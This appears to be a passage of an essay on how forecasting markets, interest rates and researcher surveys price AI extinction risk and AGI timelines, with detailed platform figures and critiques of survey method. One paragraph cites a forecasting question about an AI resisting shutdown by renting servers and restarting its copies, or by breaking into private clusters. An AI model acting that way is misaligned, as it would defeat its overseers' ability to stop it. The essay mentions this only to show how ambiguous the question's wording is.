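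For extinction, the best answer for collecting points is zero. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and values a good score after the event at m times a good score otherwise. Under the Brier score, she does best by choosing the report r that makes

qm(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

as small as possible. The answer is r = qm / (qm + 1 − q), the same formula as for the YES price. If m is zero, she should report zero.

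A forecaster who believes the probability of human extinction is 10 percent gains very little by reporting zero instead. If humanity survives, she will get a perfect Brier score of 0 rather than 0.01, and if the question is about 2100, she probably won't live to see either score. Her answer is likely to depend more on conscience and reputation than on points, which makes it much like a survey answer.

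In November 2025, jzima's (2017) Metaculus question on human extinction by 2100 stood at 1 percent. A month earlier, 76 forecasters gave a 2 percent chance on lbiii's (2024) question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*. Manifold's 14 percent is at least seven times as high as either. Neither platform rewards anyone for being right about extinction, so the gap probably comes more from who takes part, and how freely they express an opinion, than from any difference in evidence.

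### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work if the pessimist gets the money before the world ends. In 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

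Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins on paper if someone in control of an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

Each man gains in the outcome he expects, but the terms are weak evidence about the probability. Yudkowsky could instead have taken a 13-year loan, which he would also have to repay only if the world survived. Whatever he thinks of the risk, the bet is better for him only if a lender would charge more than about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Caplan likewise describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5 percent.

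The pessimist's probability matters more if he can't borrow. If he values money equally in 2017 and 2030, he expects to gain if he puts the chance of doom above 50 percent.

Caplan's 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn doubles the money in less than four years, a return of at least 19 percent a year. A pessimist with good credit could probably borrow at a lower rate, but one who can't get a bank loan or who values the publicity might still accept these terms.

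Larger bets of this kind require the optimist to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay him. If the pessimist guarantees repayment by setting aside the $200, he sets aside more than he received and has nothing extra to spend.

Caplan argues that people who took doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. The incentive is weaker than he suggests. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to extinction within four years and can borrow at 8 percent a year above inflation. For each dollar borrowed, she repays $1.36 if she survives, or 95 cents on average. Her expected gain is 5 cents per dollar, with a 70 percent chance of being left with the debt. If she prefers steady spending or hopes to help prevent the disaster, refusing the loan is consistent with her belief.

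### Contracts on smaller disasters

Exchanges could instead list AI disasters that leave most people alive and the exchange running. To get from there to extinction, an analyst would need to use

risk of extinction = (chance of a smaller disaster × chance that extinction follows) + chance of extinction without a smaller disaster first.

A contract on the smaller disaster prices only the first of these three quantities, and even that price may include an insurance premium.

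Yudkowsky made a related objection in the comments on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone, so the contract covers only cases where half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle it. Seven traders had put the chance at 5 percent by March 2025. If he is right, the contract's price could be low even if the risk of extinction is high.

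Other such contracts have just as few traders. As of February 2026, eight people had traded on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* Its prices implied a 78 percent chance of this happening by 2100. The wording excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them, so a disaster of that size might not count.

The chance that extinction follows is even harder to price. In May 2026, Manifold had a conditional contract on whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The price was 66 percent if an AI catastrophe before 2050 was followed by an insufficient response, and 4 percent if the response was adequate. Only two people had traded, and a YES holder would have to be among the survivors to benefit.

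Jack tried a longer chain in the thread on extinction before 2030, using five Metaculus forecasts:

0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 3.6 percent.

The factors ran from weak AGI by the start of 2027 to extinction after a 95 percent fall in population. Jack thought the true figure was higher because the steps were correlated. Metaculus's direct forecast at the time was 1.4 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100. The chain gave more than twice that risk, with a much earlier deadline. Its product is also sensitive to changes in a single forecast. By November 2025 the forecast for the last step had fallen to 22 percent, which by itself would cut the product to 2 percent. The later steps involve outcomes with few survivors or none, so forecasters would probably not live to be scored on them, which is the problem the chain was meant to avoid.

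### Forecasting another panel's forecast

A platform can pay everyone on time by settling a question on what another group believes. One Manifold contract resolves YES if the median researcher in the next AI Impacts survey gives more than a 5 percent chance that human-level AI will turn out extremely badly for humanity. In May 2026 the contract stood at 69 percent, with 49 traders.

Traders in this market have a good reason to predict the survey result accurately, rather than the risk itself. Someone who is certain the risk is 40 percent should still buy NO if she expects the median researcher to answer 5 percent, as in 2022. She also has to consider that people like round numbers, because a median of exactly 5 percent resolves NO and a slightly higher one resolves YES. The researchers get no reward for accuracy, so the market can only predict their opinion.

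The rewards can also be too small to attract much effort. Manifold's market *ML researchers' median probability of existential risk from AI* had 14 traders, and one user explained that if the realistic range is 5 to 35 percent, the most anyone can win is small compared with the play money they have to commit.

A more ambitious version relies on a panel to judge the risk in hindsight. On Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe that experts in 2100 will think people should have given in 2023. The contract stood at 38 percent with 17 traders. Its creator plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters and perhaps superintelligences. The contract settles only if humanity survives, so extinction would make YES and NO equally worthless, and the possibility of extinction doesn't push the price towards either side.

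Only survivors can sit on the panel, so its estimate may be too low. Suppose AI development was equally likely to be safe, with no risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 40 percent risk. The correct estimate beforehand was 20 percent. Of every 100 worlds, all 50 safe ones and, on average, 30 of the 50 dangerous ones would survive. If each surviving panel worked out which kind of world it lived in and reported that world's risk, the average answer would be 15 percent. A careful panel could correct for this by using only the evidence available in 2023, but traders would still be betting on what it would decide 77 years later.

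### Interest rates as a price that pays in advance

A trader's beliefs about extinction don't affect her choice between NO and savings, but they should affect whether she saves at all. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this in *AGI and the EMH* to look for AI forecasts in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. People who expect AI to make them rich want to spend some of that wealth early, which also raises rates. Investors who foresee either outcome can profit before it happens, once other people come to agree with them.

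A textbook formula shows the size of each effect:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + annual chance of extinction.

Here γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent and γ is 1, the rate is 3 percent. Growth of 15 percent would raise it to 16 percent. With growth still at 2 percent, an extinction risk of 2 percent a year would raise it to 5 percent.

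Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within that period, or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same evidence. In May 2023 the one-year real rate was 1.2 percent and the 30-year rate was 1.6 percent, and the paper called the one-year figure "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years.

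The argument is much weaker for extinction than for growth. Manifold's 14 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.2 percent a year, which would raise real rates by only 0.2 percentage points. Its 12 percent by 2060 would add about 0.4 points. Effects that small are hard to distinguish from the other things that move bond yields. Extinction risk alone would add five points to a ten-year rate only if investors expected a 40 percent chance of extinction within the decade. Low rates are evidence against beliefs that extreme, but not against smaller risks that most people would still find alarming.

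The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought valuable goods that money can't buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

Rates could also fall because some people lose from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe assets drops to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The model allows for differences between people, whereas the textbook formula treats the economy as one person who receives all the growth.

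A high interest rate would also be ambiguous. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect their share of AI labour to depend on their wealth. They compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which can raise interest rates. An analyst using the textbook formula might attribute the increase to expected growth or extinction.

### Bond yields after new AI models

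In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates changed around the release of new AI models, rather than interpreting the level of rates. The 2025 version covers 15 release dates from five companies in 2023 and 2024, according to MIT Sloan. Yields on long-term US Treasury bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. MIT Sloan's summary describes bond prices as falling, but prices rise when yields fall.

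*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) estimates that the releases lowered long-term Treasury yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, a large effect compared with the average yield of about 4.25 percent.

That paper also repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around the median open-weight release. When both kinds of release were included, the cumulative effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect open and closed models to have different economic effects, but a result that depends this much on which releases are included could also be partly chance.

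In a July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi extended the sample to 30 release dates from four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields still fell, mainly around releases that crowdsourced forecasters treated as good news about AI progress, and the result passed several statistical tests designed for small samples. This makes chance a less likely explanation and suggests that bond investors respond to AI news. But Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that yields should rise when powerful AI seems closer.

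The conclusion of the 2025 version, which the blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *市場は転換的なAIを信じているのか?*, allows for several explanations. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, become less certain about that growth, or decided that extreme outcomes ("doom" or "bliss") were less likely. Greater uncertainty would fit the insurance motive, since people who fear for their income want safe assets.

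A decline in investors' fear of extinction can't plausibly explain the whole drop. Under the textbook formula, it could cause a fall of 1.5 points by itself only if investors had previously put the risk of extinction at 1.5 percent a year or more. That annual risk implies a 36 percent chance of extinction over 30 years, far above what superforecasters report for the whole century. Investors would also have had to lose nearly all of that fear because companies released better AI models.

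## What AI timeline questions have traded at

Forecasting platforms and exchanges ask about AGI directly, whereas bond yields reflect investors' views on AI only indirectly. In 2026, their forecast dates for AGI ranged from 2027 to 2036. Most of that spread comes from differences in what counts as AGI and in how each site summarises its forecasts.

### The questions and their latest values

In two long-running questions, forecasters predict a date. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user called Anthony, requires a system to pass four tests. It must convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human, work out what unclear pronouns refer to, outscore three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT (a US university entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited practice. The definition in Metaculus (2023)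 also requires "a single unified software system", so four separate programs, each specialised for one test, would not count.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. The system must get through a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI. It also needs robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions. It must score at least 75 percent on every task and 90 percent on average in MMLU, a broad academic test, and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

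On Manifold, where traders bet play money, *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies those criteria, while *Will we get AGI before 2026?* used a looser definition, a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. The Kalshi prices in the table come from Solflare, and the Polymarket prices come from *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* on ClearMarket, which tracks contract rules.

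| Question | Latest value (date of copy) | What counts | Deadline | Activity | Real money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Median September 3, 2027 (October 26, 2026) | Four tests | None before 2200 | About 1,800 forecasters | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | Median November 8, 2030 (October 26, 2026) | Four harder tests, including robotics | None before late 2199 | About 1,900 forecasters | No |
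| Manifold, general AI | Mean 2036.4 (April 18, 2026) | Same as Metaculus | Range ends in 2100 | 23 traders | No |
| Manifold, AGI before 2026 | 5% (April 2025) | Any intellectual task a human can do | End of 2025 | 316 traders, 230,000 in play money | No |
| Kalshi, OpenAI and AGI | 15, 26 and 44 cents (April 3, 2026) | OpenAI's announcement | End of 2026, 2027 and 2029 | — | Yes |
| Polymarket, OpenAI and AGI | 12 cents (June 3, 2026) | OpenAI's announcement | End of 2026 | About $78,000 | Yes |

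Polymarket's $78,000 is small for a famous question. Bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. Asterisk counted dozens of Kalshi and Polymarket markets on AI questions, such as which company will have the best model on a given date, with about $25 million in volume.

Kalshi's price for "before 2030" was 48 cents when copied before mid-March and 44 cents later. The market may not have moved at all, because 48 cents was the buying price and sellers received 43.

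### How Metaculus's dates have moved

Both Metaculus medians moved later during 2025, then earlier again in the autumn of 2026. The dates below come from saved copies of the platform's pages. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* and a companion entry preserve two of them, from February and March 2026.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 |
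| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 | — |
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 | — |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | — | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | — | September 2032 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later between August 2025 and July 2026. Anyone who quoted only the figures from those two months would have reported growing doubt about AI, but by late October the median had moved almost a year earlier, reversing most of the change.

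The forecasts are also widely spread. In Metaculus's list of October 26, 2026, the middle half of the probability for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For weakly general AI, it ran from September 23, 2026 to November 2029. About a quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts, and others may have thought that an existing system already met the criteria but Metaculus had not yet resolved the question.

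If those past dates are just outdated forecasts, the headline median is too early. Removing them and spreading the remaining probability evenly between the published quartiles moves the median from September 2027 to late 2028, a shift as large as the whole change between July and October.

The dates don't fit together well either. Metaculus forecasters expect a median of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, the date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians is only approximate, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, such a mismatch on an exchange might attract a trader hoping to profit from it, which isn't possible on Metaculus.

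### Where the gaps between questions come from

An OpenAI announcement before 2027 traded at 15 cents on Kalshi on April 3 and at 12 cents on Polymarket on June 3. The passage of time alone could explain the difference. If an announcement was equally likely on every remaining day, a 15 percent chance on April 3 would have fallen to 11.8 percent by June 3 just because OpenAI had announced nothing.

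The gap between Metaculus and Manifold on general AI is larger. In spring 2026, Metaculus showed 2032 and Manifold showed 2036 under identical criteria. Metaculus publishes a median, while this Manifold market displays a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can pull upwards. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of the probability before October 2028, a quarter between then and June 2033, a quarter between then and June 2045, and a quarter after that. Using the midpoint of each of the first three periods, and counting everything in the last as June 2045, gives a Metaculus mean of 2035.8. Any realistic allowance for later dates puts that mean past Manifold's 2036.4. The 23 Manifold traders may therefore have expected AGI slightly sooner than Metaculus forecasters did.

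The same confusion may affect news reports. The Information says Manifold's traders think it is "a coin flip" whether AGI arrives before or after 2036. If that year came from a market that displays a mean, the date at which the odds are even could be several years earlier.

Kalshi's companion contract, on whether any company would announce AGI before 2030, traded at 71 percent. Metaculus's quartiles from October 2025 imply about a 32 percent chance of general AI by the same date, if the probability is spread evenly between quartiles. If both numbers are read as the chance of AGI by 2030, the gap of almost 40 points needs explaining.

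The definitions explain much of the difference. A company can announce AGI under any definition it likes, including one that doesn't require a robot to assemble a model car. Kalshi's prices suggest that traders expect generous definitions. The contract on OpenAI announcing AGI traded at 44 to 48 cents and the one on any company at 71, so traders gave at least 23 points to outcomes in which another company announces AGI by the deadline and OpenAI does not. The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) shows that by September 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was already saying that AGI was here. A standard based on one executive's statement is much easier to meet than four tests, though a contract's rules might not count such a statement.

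Both figures refer to the end of 2029, so the deadline doesn't explain the gap between them. The participants also differ. An exchange may attract people who know what AI companies plan to announce, while Metaculus attracts people who like careful forecasting. Nobody has measured how much this difference affects AGI forecasts.

Incentives and ambiguity aversion would both tend to narrow the gap, so neither explains it. Lock-up cost tends to leave an expensive YES contract underpriced, so Kalshi's traders may have believed the probability was above 71 percent. Under the worst-case rule, ambiguity aversion would raise Metaculus forecasts that are below 50 percent, and the pull towards 50 cents would lower a price of 71 cents. If ambiguity aversion did affect these numbers, the definitions and the participants would have to account for a larger gap than the one observed.

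### When the wording decides the payout

A trader may know an event's probability and still not know whether a contract will pay. This is unclear resolution, and it can move a price without any dislike of unknown odds. Suppose the chance that an outcome falls into a disputed grey area is u. Outside the grey area the event happens with probability q, and in a dispute the chance of a YES ruling is v. The contract is then worth

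price = (1 − u) × q + u × v.

The table shows the result when one outcome in five ends in dispute.

| Chance of the event in clear cases | Disputes always go to NO | Disputes are a coin flip | Disputes always go to YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 cents | 14 cents | 24 cents |
| 40% | 32 cents | 42 cents | 52 cents |
| 95% | 76 cents | 86 cents | 96 cents |

If rulings are as likely to be YES as NO, prices move towards 50 cents, as they do in Hassett and Zhong's model of unknown odds. If the exchange reads its rules strictly, YES costs less at every probability, which looks like a true discount on AI. Ambiguity aversion alone can't lower the price at every probability. In both cases the price correctly values the payout, but it isn't the probability of the event itself.

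Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, guessed that a third of Metaculus's AI questions and two-thirds of Manifold's were worded unclearly enough to shift his probability by more than 10 percent. He thought fewer than 5 percent of Polymarket's markets were contentious. These are one forecaster's impressions, and the Polymarket figure covers markets on all topics, not only AI.

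He notes that most questions about AI benchmarks don't specify whether a system may search the web, or try a problem many times and submit its most common answer, though either could change the score. At one point, two of the three Manifold questions in which he had invested most depended heavily on details that their creators had not settled. He thought platforms could easily halve the number of unclear AI questions, but would struggle to get it down to 5 percent.

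Pfau also found the problem in a forecasting study, where one condition was that an AI system could resist attempts to shut it down "in the wild". Forecasters could read this as requiring the AI only to rent servers from several companies and restart its copies, or to break into secured private computer clusters, which is far harder. He estimated that such different readings could explain up to a tenfold disagreement in probabilities. If so, wording could matter more than any of the price effects researchers have measured in laboratories.

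According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member settles disputes at Kalshi, while Polymarket relies on a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners, so each has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to. That is usually for the correct answer, but the correct answer is not always obvious. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He then wore a jacket that only some of the press called a suit, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on NO.

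An AGI announcement could easily produce the same kind of dispute. An OpenAI executive might say that a new model is "basically AGI", or that it meets one definition of the term. ClearMarket grades the rules of Polymarket's contract a C because they rely on a consensus of reporting and have no tiebreaker. A trader at 12 cents is therefore betting on what OpenAI announces, how journalists describe it and how UMA token holders vote.

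Traders can estimate how the vote will go and include that estimate in the price, as the formula does, or they can demand a better price because they dislike not knowing the outcome. The second response is a form of ambiguity aversion, but it concerns the vote rather than AI. Rewriting the contract would remove it without making the odds of AGI any less uncertain.

Unclear resolution also affects which questions exchanges offer. Astral Codex Ten's list of large questions that real-money exchanges don't offer includes whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned. Some of the questions are too distant, some depend on a condition, and some are hard to settle. The AI questions that do trade are the ones that are easier to turn into contracts, so their prices may be a poor guide to how traders would price the rest.

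### The record on resolved AI questions

Metaculus's average Brier scores are public, and one tabulation of them separates AI questions from the rest. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Time before the question resolved | All questions, community forecast | AI questions, community forecast | AI questions, Metaculus's own weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
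| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| Six months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| One year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

The Metaculus community's AI forecasts made at least six months ahead were about as accurate as always answering 50 percent. Metaculus's weighted forecast was much more accurate on the same questions, so the individual predictions contained useful information that the ordinary average didn't capture. The AGI figures people quote come from the community forecast.

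Only 21 AI questions had forecasts six months ahead, and only 13 had them a year ahead. With so few questions, three or four confident forecasts that turned out wrong would be enough to create the whole six-month gap between AI and other questions. Categories also differ in difficulty. If a tenth of the events in a category happen, a forecaster can score 0.09 by answering 10 percent every time, but if half of them happen, the best score from giving the same answer every time is 0.25.

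Kalshi and Polymarket have far more resolved contracts. Asterisk examined 5,703 that it considered potentially useful, and found that heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. It judged that the AI markets were not good enough to help anyone make a decision. For example, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI resolve using a ranking based on user votes. No published study appears to plot outcomes against prices for real-money AI contracts.

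The Brier score measures the size of errors but not their direction. The best evidence on direction comes from numerical forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

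In his forecasts for a panel of experts, Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people predicted. AI had reached 40 percent a year earlier and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

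Forecasters did not underestimate AI on every question. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The underestimates are also not independent, because a single acceleration in AI after 2024 could make dozens of benchmark forecasts too low at once. They are therefore much weaker evidence than dozens of separate mistakes would be.

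### Looking for a discount in these numbers

If AI contracts traded at a discount, YES would win more often than its price implied at every price level. If prices were instead pulled towards 50 cents, this would happen only among contracts priced above 50 cents. The benchmark forecasts resemble a discount on fast progress, since results were repeatedly higher than forecast.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and neither is a dislike of unknown odds. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the older, slower trend. That is reasonable if both seem equally likely, but too low if the fast trend continues. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the scale that AI progress tends to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like one from 10 to 12.

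Expired AGI contracts, by contrast, seem to have been overpriced. In early 2025, Kalshi traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of that year at about 24 percent, and Polymarket traders put it at about 27 percent. Both deadlines passed without an announcement. Metaculus's question on whether OpenAI would claim that its model GPT-5 was AGI also resolved NO.

Until somebody announces AGI, every contract whose deadline passes must settle as NO, however well traders priced it. If the true chances in three successive years were 5, 10 and 15 percent, there would still be a 73 percent chance that all three contracts settled as NO. The losses of YES buyers before the first announcement are therefore very weak evidence that they overpaid.

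If Metaculus forecasters had always placed AGI too late and corrected this as evidence arrived, their median would tend to move earlier. It moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although since February 2025 it has moved three years later and then more than two years earlier. The long-run shift could reflect that bias, but it could equally reflect AI progress that nobody had good reason to expect in 2020.

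Data from resolved questions show that forecasters underestimated recent technical progress, but they don't show that AI contracts trade at a discount because their odds are unknown.

### Do narrow targets make market dates earlier?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation drafted mostly by language models under human direction, gives another explanation for early dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that a platform needs criteria that somebody can verify, which makes the target narrower and easier to reach. They therefore expect market timelines to be shorter than survey timelines, and cite Metaculus's median of about 2033 and a survey median of 2047.

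Metaculus's two questions offer a partial test of how criteria affect the date, since they share a platform and scoring. The question with easier criteria has always had the earlier date, by more than five years in October 2025 and about three a year later, so easier criteria clearly bring the date forward. Manifold's small market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* also supports the review. Its seven traders gave a 76 percent chance that the system that meets the general AI question's criteria will not strike the market's creator as AGI.

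But a precise definition of AGI can also be hard to meet. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares an expert panel with other forecasters. The panel's definition, which is more exact than most, requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date is 2050.

Criteria can exclude systems that most people would call AGI. A program that did every office job but couldn't guide a robot would meet Manifold's loose definition but not Metaculus's. In early 2025, Manifold's traders gave AGI, loosely defined, a 47 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while Metaculus's median for general AI was 2030. The looser question had the earlier date, contrary to the review's prediction. Metaculus's easier question also allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, a limit that a chatbot trained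 on much of the internet would probably break however good its maths.

The review's comparison also mixes several differences. The survey dates from 2023, and Metaculus's median for general AI moved by three years within eight months of 2025, so part of the 14-year gap could come from when the forecasts were made. The respondents also differ. Metaculus is not strictly a market, and the real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket concern announcements and give no date for AGI itself. Isolating the effect of the target would require asking survey respondents Metaculus's question, word for word, in the same month.

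## How surveys turn unknown odds into AI arrival dates

Sarma and colleagues compare Metaculus's forecast with a survey date of 2047 from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Changes in the wording of survey questions have moved the dates by decades, although surveys avoid the distortions that lock-up costs and trading rules can cause in markets.

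### From 20,000 emails to one curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 the researchers invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk. Participants received about $50, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

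For the main question, respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047.

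Averaging the years themselves would give absurd results. A few people gave enormous numbers, so the mean answer for when the chance would reach 90 percent was about 457,000 years away, while the median was 50 years.

The average curve can pass through 50 percent even if hardly anyone thinks the odds are even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found something close to this in a companion question about the automation of all occupations. The fitted curves' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. Manski's warning about market prices applies here too, since the average doesn't show whether people are each unsure or firmly disagree with each other.

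Averaging probabilities also gives little weight to extreme doubt. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the average is 5.5 percent. If the second person says 0.1 percent instead, the average falls only to 5.05 percent. Combining the same answers by the geometric mean of their odds would give 3.2 percent in the first case and 1.0 percent in the second. The choice of curve matters little to the overall result, but a fitted curve can misrepresent individuals. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent.

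The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The figures below for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | — | — | 2061 | 2136 |
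| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that 27-year drop, and the other 19 come from the expected arrival date moving from 2061 to 2042. The 2042 forecast predates the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers believed when it was published.

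Low response rates probably make the dates slightly too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, and in 2023 they were only 84 percent as likely as the average invitee to respond. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey gets its names. If these researchers expect AI sooner than academics do, including too few of them makes the date later. Both effects are probably smaller than the effects of wording.

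### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks respondents when AI will reach a given milestone, and randomly assigns each person one of two question formats. Some name the years by which the chance of reaching the milestone will be 10, 50 and 90 percent. Others give the chance that AI will reach it within set numbers of years. A person with consistent beliefs should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

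In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. For respondents asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the gap in 2023. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

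Adamczewski reports the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

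This gap could arise if respondents have a range of probabilities in mind. Suppose a researcher finds several probability curves plausible. When the survey asks for the year of even odds, she names the earliest year in which any of her curves reaches 50 percent. When it asks for the chance within 20 years, she gives the lowest chance on any of them. Straight lines between the median year answers for all tasks imply chances of 23, 50 and 77 percent after 10, 20 and 40 years. People who were asked for probabilities gave 10, 30 and 50 percent, so ranges 13, 20 and 27 points wide would cover the difference.

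A range of probabilities doesn't explain why a respondent would choose the optimistic end for one question format and the sceptical end for the other. The worst-case rule for scored forecasts doesn't explain this either, because it moves probabilities towards 50 percent. At 10 and 20 years, the probabilities people gave were further from 50 percent than the answers given as years imply.

If unknown odds caused the gap, it should also be widest for the questions people know least about. For shop assistants, a familiar job, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50 percent chance of automation by 2043, but about 85 percent of those asked when the chance would reach 50 percent chose 2043 or earlier. For automating all tasks, switching formats doubled the median wait for a 10 percent chance, from 5 years to 10. For automating all occupations, which divided respondents most, it lengthened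 that wait only from 40 years to 50. These results don't support unknown odds as the explanation, though the test is rough because the first comparison uses a 50 percent chance and the others use 10 percent.

Inattention doesn't explain the gap well either. Careless respondents might enter much the same rising series of numbers for any question, but the median probabilities were 10, 30 and 50 percent for tasks and 0, 2 and 10 percent for occupations, so most people must have noticed what the question was about. Differing definitions can't be the cause, because people in both formats read the same definition.

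A simpler possibility is that asking for a year assumes the machines will arrive. Doubters can easily enter zero when asked for a probability, but when asked for a year they have to invent a distant one. The handful of enormous answers suggests that some people did so, while others may have settled for a round number such as 50 or 100. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a survey could do so by adding a "never" option to the questions that ask for years.

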